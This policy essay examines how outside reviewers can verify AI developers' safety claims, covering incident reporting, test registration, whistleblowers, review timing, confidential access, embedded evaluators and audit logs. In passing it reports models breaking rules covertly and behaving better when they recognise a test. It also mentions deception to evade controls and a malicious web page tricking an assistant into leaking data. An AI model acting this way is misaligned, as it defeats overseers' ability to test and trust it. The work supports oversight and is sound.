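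In the first part of each delay, the developer didn't know about the incident; in the second, the developer knew but the public didn't. A reviewer who asked Google in June for every such incident could have received an honest list that omitted this one, because Google didn't yet know about it. Greater openness can shorten only the second part. To shorten the first, a company has to monitor its models well enough to notice what they do.

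SB 53 probably would not have required either company to report its incident to California. The law mostly defines a critical safety incident as an event that causes death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline gives the company no reason to look harder for incidents.

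On September 16, six days after emailing the Australian agency, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare incident was not among them. A reader could have confirmed every detail in all six reports and still not have known about it. Tom's Hardware suggests an innocent reason for the omission, that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

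OpenAI could publish the number of cases waiting on that track without revealing their details. Companies number their invoices in sequence partly so that an auditor can spot a missing one, and developers could number incidents the same way, starting from the first alert. A reviewer who saw incidents 41 and 43 but not 42 would ask about the missing one. This would not help if nobody had opened a file on the incident.

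Suppliers can help account for findings as well as chips. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside tester, told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, and that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests. A reviewer with permission to see Irregular's list could have compared it with what each developer had published, and might have noticed Google's omission weeks before the newspaper did. Developers could make this possible by giving reviewers the right to question outside testers and writing that right into the testers' contracts.

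### Registering tests before running them

A company that runs many tests can mislead readers without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to report. Suppose each of five versions of a test has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If staff run all five and publish only the most favorable result, the model has a 67 percent chance of looking safe, assuming the tests' mistakes are unrelated.

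Medical researchers have had this problem for decades. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator considered 38 of the 74 positive. Only 51 of the trials had appeared in journals, and 48 of those looked positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent had succeeded, when the true figure was about half. Turner and his colleagues could find the missing trials only because the companies had told the regulator about them beforehand.

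An AI company could do the same with safety tests. Before testing, it would give a reviewer a dated plan that names the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, and the result that would count as crossing a threshold. The reviewer would later check that every test in the plan had a reported result. The plan could stay confidential if publishing it would help attackers or let a future model learn the questions.

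A plan would also make it harder for a company to change its method after seeing the results. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic followed up on only the five worrying answers. If it had been required to plan the follow-up in advance, a reviewer could have asked it to contact some of the other eleven employees too.

Testers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, especially when a model does something strange, so the company should be able to add tests and record why. Staff could cheat by trying a test privately and registering it only if they liked the result. The reviewer could make this harder by choosing some of the tests or adding a few the company hasn't seen. But registration can't cover what nobody planned to look for, such as an agent's visit to a Medicare website.

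### People who know what is missing

Employees may be the only source of information about a finding that nobody recorded or a model that ran on an undeclared cluster. Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected reporting channels and rewards for whistleblowers among their safeguards against omission.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who helped train an undeclared model might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law may still help. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers also dropped contractors from the protections. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

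The law also limits whom an employee may tell. It lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not an outside reviewer. A developer could fix this by stating in its contract with the reviewer that employees may speak freely without retaliation.

Whistleblowing works best for secrets that many people share. Suppose each person who knows about an omission has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. If 30 people know about a hidden training run, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 79 percent. If only two people know about a bad test result, the chance is about 10 percent. A reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise these figures to 96 percent and 19 percent, so the test result would probably still stay secret that year.

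The size of the reward also matters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. California has no such scheme for SB 53, whose maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if it paid 30 percent, an employee who exposed a single violation would receive at most $300,000, which may be much less than their shares in the company are worth.

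## Can a review finish before the systems it covers have changed?

Even a reviewer who sees every model, test and finding sees them only as they were during the review. Developers keep releasing new models and adjusting old ones, so a correct conclusion can be out of date by the time the public reads it.

Anthropic's larger releases between June and November 2026 show how little time a reviewer may have:

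| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous release in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 48 |

The average gap was 38 days. Anthropic also released smaller models in between, including Sonnet 5 on June 30 and, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*, Haiku 5.5 in October. The 2025 estimate of 110 days between major releases is much longer, but it may not count updates such as Fable 5.1.

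Models also lose the lead in capability quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test scores into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If a review of a leading model starts on release day and takes longer than that, it will usually describe a model that is no longer the most capable available, though being overtaken doesn't make the review's findings false.

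### How long reviewers get

Reviews take from a few weeks at the lowest of the four assurance levels to several years at the third. Outside testing of a model before its release usually lasts a few weeks or less.

The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before a release. OpenAI answered two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. These are the companies' own figures, and other testers may have had less time. The UK AI Security Institute got access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before Anthropic released it.

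More recent cases suggest little improvement. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks related to AI research. It said this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model can do something dangerous, but it is very little time to find out how a company decided what to do about it.

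A test that finishes before a model's public release may still come too late for its internal deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had begun using the model widely internally. xAI said its outside tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal use. A reviewer concerned about internal deployment would need to start before broad internal use begins, which is one reason to embed evaluators in a company.

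### A ten-week review of Fable 5.1

Suppose a reviewer starts work on September 1, the day Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, to find out whether its filters block dangerous biology requests and whether the right people saw the test results before the launch. The reviewer spends two weeks arranging access, five weeks testing the filters and interviewing staff, and two weeks writing. Anthropic then has a week to check the draft for mistakes and confidential information. The review comes out on November 10, one day after Anthropic releases Fable 5.2.

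The finding about the filters describes Fable 5.1 as it was in September or October. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic says that the biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before and produce fewer unnecessary blocks. Both claims may be true, but if the safeguards let through more harmless requests, they have changed, and the reviewer would have to test them again to know whether they also let through more harmful ones.

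The finding about the launch stays valid longer. If the right people saw the test results before September 1, that will still be true in ten years. But the finding is only indirect evidence about what happened before November 9, and readers in November will probably care more about the new model.

The starting date can affect whether a ten-week review comes out before a newer model in the same line. A review of Fable 5 that began on June 9 would have come out on August 18, two weeks before the model's successor. A review of Opus 5 that began on July 24 would have come out on October 2, ten days after Opus 5.5.

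### When the model stays the same

A finding can also become outdated without a new model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model that make an earlier finding unreliable. A developer might rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool, or change the rules that decide which model answers which request. It could also make the system safer by tightening a filter, so that an unfavourable finding is no longer accurate.

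Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) shows how much configuration matters. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, so a reviewer could correctly report that Fable 5.1 blocks a cybersecurity request, and the same finding could be wrong for Mythos 5.1.

Products change often. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its Claude apps list 11 changes on seven different days in November 2026. Some, such as a way to track spending by project, have little to do with safety, but others give Claude new ways to act. On November 20, Anthropic gave business customers access to a test version of a feature that lets Claude see a user's screen and work in desktop apps. Four days later, it announced a feature that lets Claude send files to other apps the user has connected.

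A reviewer might have tested in October whether a malicious web page could trick Claude into leaking a private document. If Claude had no way to send the document anywhere, the reviewer could reasonably have reported a low risk. After November 24, the same model might have had a way to send it. Customers could read about this change, but a company has less reason to announce that it has made a filter slightly less strict.

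Changes are harder to track when models work together. According to Goel, Fable 5.2 can delegate simpler tasks to smaller models, and those models can consult it on difficult ones. A reviewer who tests the combination would therefore have to retest it when Anthropic replaces any of the models, even if Fable has not changed.

### Which findings last longest

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of a review to how quickly its subject changes. Applied to process claims, their scheme looks roughly like this:

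| Process claim | How its subject changes | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team can block a release | Slowly, as managers and policies change | Once or twice a year |
| Staff feel able to report problems | Slowly, though a crisis or a round of departures could speed it up | Once or twice a year |
| The committee saw the test results before this launch | In bursts, with a new decision at each launch | At each launch |
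| Staff investigated this incident and fixed its cause | In bursts, after incidents | After each incident |
| The filter runs on every public product | Possibly every day | Continuously |

The slow group can also change quickly. Anthropic released five new versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, one of which removed a requirement to pause training. An annual review finished in January would have described rules that no longer applied by March. A new chief executive could also change how much power the safety team has in practice, even if the written policy stayed the same.

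### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous review

Periodic review doesn't delay releases and lets reviewers plan their work, but it leaves long gaps between reviews. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits, as well as independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If one of these evaluations had taken place on June 9, Anthropic could have released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before the next. That schedule would suit reviewing how the company makes decisions, but on its own it would miss many changes to models.

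Event-triggered review closes some of these gaps by starting whenever a company releases a model, begins a large training run or has a serious incident. The reviewer can examine the decision while people still remember it. A regulator could also require the company to delay a release until the reviewer finishes.

A four-week wait would use up more than half of a typical seven-week lead if competitors kept to their own schedules. A developer would lose less of its lead if every developer had to wait. It could also work on its next model in the meantime, so it might release just as many models a year, each a month later. But customers would have to wait for safety improvements too, and urgent fixes would need an exemption. If staff could use the model during the wait, the delay would not reduce the risks of internal deployment.

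Continuous review relies mostly on software. A monitoring program could send 500 new harmful requests to a public product every night and count how many get through. If the filter normally misses 4 percent, about 20 would get through. A rise to 8 percent would mean about 40, which the reviewer would notice the next morning. A rise to 5 percent would mean about 25, which could easily be chance on one night but would be obvious after a month. The company would have to agree not to block the account without knowing which one it is, since it could otherwise give that account a stricter filter.

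This monitoring works well for claims about configuration but can't show whether a committee considered the results properly. At the third assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review major decisions as they happen and to have continuous access to internal messages about safety. A company would have to trust its auditors a great deal to allow this, and its staff might write less frankly.

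### Putting an expiry date on a finding

A reviewer who can't keep a finding up to date can at least state when readers should stop relying on it. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid if any of them changes materially. Similarly, an aviation company that changes its operations so that it no longer meets the requirements of its approval has to seek an amendment.

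In the review of Fable 5.1, the finding about biology filters could become outdated when Anthropic replaces the model, changes the filters or connects a tool that can order laboratory supplies. The finding about who saw the test results would still hold, but the reviewers should state which launch it covers.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. One version of Anthropic's desktop app updates about once a day, so a certificate that lapsed with every update would be useless. A certificate that lapsed only with a new model would stay valid even after the app added file transfers. There is no agreed threshold between these two. Companies can help by telling reviewers about planned changes, but they would then decide which ones to mention.

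A company could also exploit an expiry rule. If a reviewer found that a filter failed, the company could make a small change and say that the finding no longer applied. Favourable findings should therefore expire when the system changes, but unfavourable ones should stand until someone outside the company has tested the fix.

### Too few reviewers

Anthropic released four of its larger models between June 9 and September 22. Reviewing each for four weeks would have taken one team 16 of the 22 weeks before Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, leaving about six weeks for everything else. Four developers releasing models this often would keep three teams busy almost all the time. Releases also bunch together. Epoch AI's records show that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on February 5, 2026. When that happens, one model has to wait for a team or be released without a review.

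Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a review at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. Reviewing each of a developer's larger releases would cost about $3 million to $6 million a year if they came as often as Anthropic's recently have. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for continuous review at the higher levels is in the same range, so continuous review may not cost much more than a long series of short reviews.

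Qualified people are harder to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He also says that auditors mainly need access to people, not documents. Interviews take up the developer's time as well as the reviewer's, and staff are likely to be busiest just before a launch.

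Irwin reports that one bill in preparation would have the government do some of the reviewing while independent organisations grow. That might shorten the queue, unless the government recruits from the same small group of people.

### Would it help to review the company instead?

If models change too quickly for a review to finish, reviewers could focus on the company that makes them. A company that reliably tests its models, listens to objections and fixes problems should handle the next release well. Brundage and colleagues also consider the company as a whole the most important thing to audit.

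Frequent releases even make it easier to tell whether staff follow the procedure routinely or only when it is convenient. With one larger release every 38 days, a reviewer has nine or ten decisions a year to examine instead of three or four.

Some evidence about a company also carries over from one model to the next. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol partly by using OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier study of four companies. However, METR needed OpenAI to update the answers, and they were still self-reported.

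A recent review of a whole company gives a more mixed result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed employees. The whole project took longer. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the process had begun earlier in the year.

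METR published its assessment on November 5, four days before Fable 5.2 came out. The release did not make the assessment obsolete, because METR had examined Anthropic's rate of progress and had seen test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

But the rate of progress can change quickly too. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares this estimate of about 1.9 times with the estimate of at least 1.5 times published six weeks earlier in the Opus 5.5 system card. METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3, so the increase may reflect better data instead of faster research. Either way, the November estimate gave readers a noticeably different picture from the September one. Outsiders would also struggle to judge when the November estimate is out of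 date, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Reviewing the company is therefore most useful for checking claims about who has authority and whether staff usually follow the rules. It can't show that the filter on Fable 5.2 works, since a careful team can still make a mistake. A good record is also weaker evidence when a model requires a new kind of decision. If the first nine models were well below a danger threshold, a reviewer could learn little from the company's handling of them about what its managers would do with a tenth that crossed it. The tenth release would need its own review, even if the reviewer had approved the company's procedures a month earlier.

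## How can reviewers inspect confidential material safely?

An outsider reviewing even one release decision has to read files that mix harmless facts with secrets. The minutes that show when a safety committee met may also describe how to get past a filter. Courts and merging companies have long let outsiders read files like these under restrictions. AI researchers are also trying newer methods that depend on special hardware or on AI systems that do the reading.

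| Arrangement | Who sees the material | Who controls the machine | What can leave | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room | Named reviewers, on site | The company | Notes and a few printed pages | Particular documents, such as a dated approval |
| Clean team under a nondisclosure agreement | A few specialists, who keep it from their colleagues | Either side | The specialists' conclusions | Technical judgments, such as whether staff tested the right laboratory steps |
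| Company-issued device | Reviewers with an account like an employee's | The company | Drafts, after a check for secrets | How staff worked, from messages, tickets and logs |
| Compartmentalised team | One group inside the reviewing organisation | Usually the company | Findings, but not working files | Whatever the group's access covers |
| Secure enclave | Neither side sees the other's secrets | Neither side alone | A result that both sides agreed on beforehand | How a model performs on a secret test |
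| AI reader | An AI system, while people see only its answers | Whoever the contract names | Short answers | Simple facts about a large number of files |

### Rooms, clean teams and company laptops

Software patent lawsuits use a well-tested version of the reading room. Under a model order from the federal court in Northern California, one side's experts can read the other side's source code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can ask for printouts of limited portions. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may not help write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. AI developers could use a similar rule to stop a reviewer from joining a rival's research team right after a review.

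A reading room works well for a short list of documents, but some reviews involve far more. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, which would have taken one person about 15 working weeks at 30 seconds each. If the company chooses which documents go into the room, the reviewer also can't tell what it left out.

When competitors merge, competition law restricts what they can tell each other before the deal closes, so they often use a clean team, a small separate group that reads both sides' prices and gives managers only totals. In an AI review, two biologists could read the threat model and tell the other reviewers only whether the company had tested the right laboratory steps. Apollo Research has a similar policy of limiting sensitive information to as few people as is practical. The drawback is that the other reviewers can't check the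 biologists' reasoning.

A nondisclosure agreement can give a company more control than it needs to protect its secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defined "confidential" as everything the evaluator learned on site, the company would in effect have a veto over the report. Limiting the definition to a short list of protected subjects would avoid this.

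If reviewers work on company laptops, the company can block copying and record every file they open. These records make leaks easier to trace, but they also show the company what the reviewers are interested in. For example, a manager who saw three searches for the same biology test in one morning could guess the topic of the next interview.

Employees who want to talk privately have a similar problem. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking secrets about model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

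Greenblatt had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been on the OpenAI team that worked with METR. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were fair, but employees may become more guarded either way. A company could reduce this fear by giving written approval for a private channel for staff to speak to reviewers.

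Compartmentalised teams keep a developer's secrets from the reviewer's other staff. METR has such a team at Anthropic, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reports that stricter measures were under discussion, including one that would stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. If four developers each required a separate team of six, METR would need 24 people, about half its staff even if it employs 50. Another measure would have the developer's employees watch embedded teams as they work, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of a company observer.

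### Enclaves and AI readers

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. In an AI evaluation, the developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave and the evaluator sends encrypted test questions. A program that both sides have approved decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the test, and releases only the agreed result. Each side can first check a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running.

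Sometimes the reviewer has secrets too. A government laboratory may have classified questions about nuclear weapons that it can't show to a developer, and the developer may refuse to give up control of its model weights. Neither a reading room nor a company laptop would help, because one side would still have to reveal something.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the method in a very small pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The partners used public test questions and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They showed that the parts could work together, but they had no real secrets to protect. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether an enclave would withstand a determined attacker, or what it would cost to run a model hundreds of times larger across many processors.

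Even a full-scale enclave would limit what an evaluator could learn. If it releases only a score, the evaluator can't read a strange answer and ask a follow-up question. Enclaves are also designed to check claims about a model's outputs. A company could put its committee's minutes into one, but a program would have to interpret them.

An AI system could inspect large numbers of confidential files for reviewers. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 approval records show that staff skipped a required step. The system finds 90 percent of these breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other records. It would flag about 109 records, but only 9 would be real breaches. The total alone would badly mislead a reviewer. If the reviewer could also read the 109 flagged records in a supervised room, the system would save almost 99 percent of the reading.

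The reviewer would also have to test the AI system first, perhaps by adding 50 fake breaches and counting how many it found. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues make the general point in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect AI agents' records need to be evaluated too. Even short answers can reveal secrets. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the company would want to limit what the reviewer could ask.

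### Why some evaluators want to see inside the model

Most outside testers still have only black-box access. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute that Miles Brundage launched, argues that black-box access is no longer enough to judge the risk of losing control of AI, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

Apollo and OpenAI measured this effect in the o3 model by editing its written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate at which the model secretly broke rules rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A black-box tester can't run this experiment. Editing might change the model's behaviour for other reasons, such as the altered text reading oddly, but that would not easily explain why the two edits had opposite effects.

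A model can also recognize many tests without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic studied the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the model put its recognition into words at a rate of 0.8 percent. If those measurements are right, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed almost nine in ten cases. The internal signs are less certain than a written remark, though, because they may partly reflect something else that tests have in common.

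Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive at least the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. Some developers can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. It proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

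Apollo would benefit from this rule, since testing models is its main work, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who does the testing. The security problem is serious because a thief who stole a model with its safeguards removed could do much more harm than one who stole a tester's ordinary account. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments and leaves the technical details to future research.

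Reviewers need access to people and decisions as well as to the model, because white-box access wouldn't help them find out whether managers listened to the safety team.

### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Reuters quotes him saying they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge, including giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

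In principle, embedded evaluators could check process claims far better than visitors can. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe a model during training, follow decisions about it, talk to staff, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator who was present before a launch could see which results the committee received and whether anyone objected, instead of reconstructing this from minutes months later.

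OpenAI published its own principles a few days after the pledges. According to Reuters, it said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope beforehand prevents arguments later, but it also lets a company exclude an awkward subject. For example, METR's agreed questions about the Hugging Face incident did not cover how OpenAI's staff behaved.

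On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter with more demanding terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want at least the following:

- Evaluators have full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
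- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
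- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter and Anthropic's first embedded partnership came out on the same day, and the partnership would not have met the first condition. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a commercial deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. By publishing a damaging report about Claude, Faculty could hurt a product that its parent company helps clients adopt. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this conflict of interest.

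Anthropic is also paying for Faculty's work, although it thinks pooled or government money should replace company money in the long run. The letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings, so it would permit a flat fee. METR planned to fund its own work at Anthropic, according to AFP. Faculty may still do the work well, and the deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers.

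### What companies have agreed to since October

Reuters reports that as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by October 8. Anthropic disputed that description of its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI's agreements followed on November 16.

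| Terms | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Equal to senior staff who do similar work | Evaluator decides; redactions on five grounds, within a time limit |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
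| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence on four agreed claims, from selected models and staff | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with desks, company hardware and internal accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information, and the models' architecture, meaning their basic design. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety. The researchers OpenAI fired had warned that new designs might let models think for longer without writing their reasoning down. An evaluator who couldn't see the architecture might therefore miss why a monitor had stopped working. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

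Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get less access than METR, which is in the third, but have similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to soften its first report, and the public could not see what Anthropic had refused to approve.

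OpenAI's agreement with Apollo starts from specific claims instead of general access. Apollo will assess whether four statements are true:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence Apollo needs depends on the claim it is assessing. For the first claim, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code and data, examine which behaviour earned rewards during training, and question versions of the model saved along the way. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. If something important is missing, Apollo can tell readers which claim it could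 not fully assess.

This design makes clear what a favourable report would mean, whereas a reader may not know which files a team with broad access opened. But all four claims could be true at a company whose managers ignore its safety team. A reviewer could use the same design for a process claim, such as "the safety committee saw every required result before it approved this release". The reviewer would then need test logs, committee papers, and private interviews with people who attended the meeting.

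Apollo's terms for interviews would make that difficult. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish information from these interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager overruled her in a meeting that nobody recorded. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, which could harm the company now that California is suing it. But a spoken account is often the only evidence of whether a safety team had real power.

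The other three agreements at OpenAI are also limited in scope. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed in October, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than assessment.

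Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, at least for this first phase. OpenAI describes the work as supporting its White House commitments, which require much less than Altman's pledge.

### Costs of letting reviewers in

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator who works at two companies could unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other, because people can't choose to forget a design. Limiting what each evaluator sees and requiring a waiting period between companies reduce this risk, but they also leave fewer evaluators available when they are already scarce.

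The burden on staff time is probably smaller. If six evaluators each interviewed three employees a week for an hour, and each employee spent another hour finding files, the company would lose 36 hours a week, about one full-time employee's work. But most of those hours would come from the few people who know the most.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff.

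Bank examiners also show how working inside a company can weaken a reviewer's judgment. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not acted sooner before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised. One person he interviewed said they had seen this "capture" begin within three weeks on the job.

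AI evaluators may be more exposed to this, because many of them already know the people they assess. NPR reports that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR disclosed this and has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A ban on all such ties could therefore exclude most qualified reviewers.

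Rotating evaluators every few months would help, although each new evaluator would have to learn how the company works. A colleague who has never worked on site could also challenge the draft report, but compartmentalisation may mean they aren't allowed to see the evidence.

The public has to trust both the evaluator's judgment and the editing. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said the edits had not changed their main conclusions. Readers can't check that without the earlier draft. If two evaluators from different organisations saw the same evidence and published separately, readers could at least compare their accounts.

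Reviewers with close ties to a company sometimes still criticise it. From 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances inspected its equipment and source code. A senior British cyber security official chaired the centre's oversight board, which in 2018 and 2019 published reports critical of Huawei's engineering. The board also disclosed that the centre could not reliably confirm that the code it had inspected matched the software in use. Huawei had a strong reason to keep cooperating after those reports, because the British government could restrict its sales to phone networks. METR and Apollo have no comparable power over the companies that give them access.

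## What can tamper-evident logs and cryptographic attestation prove?

Like Huawei's inspectors, a reviewer at an AI company can't be sure that the files they are shown are authentic, because someone could have edited them first. The company can reduce this problem with a tamper-evident log, a record built so that outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. Related tools can show which program a computer ran, or that a secret model gave a particular answer. Some of these tools add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, while others multiply it by 40 or more.

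### Hashes, chains and trees

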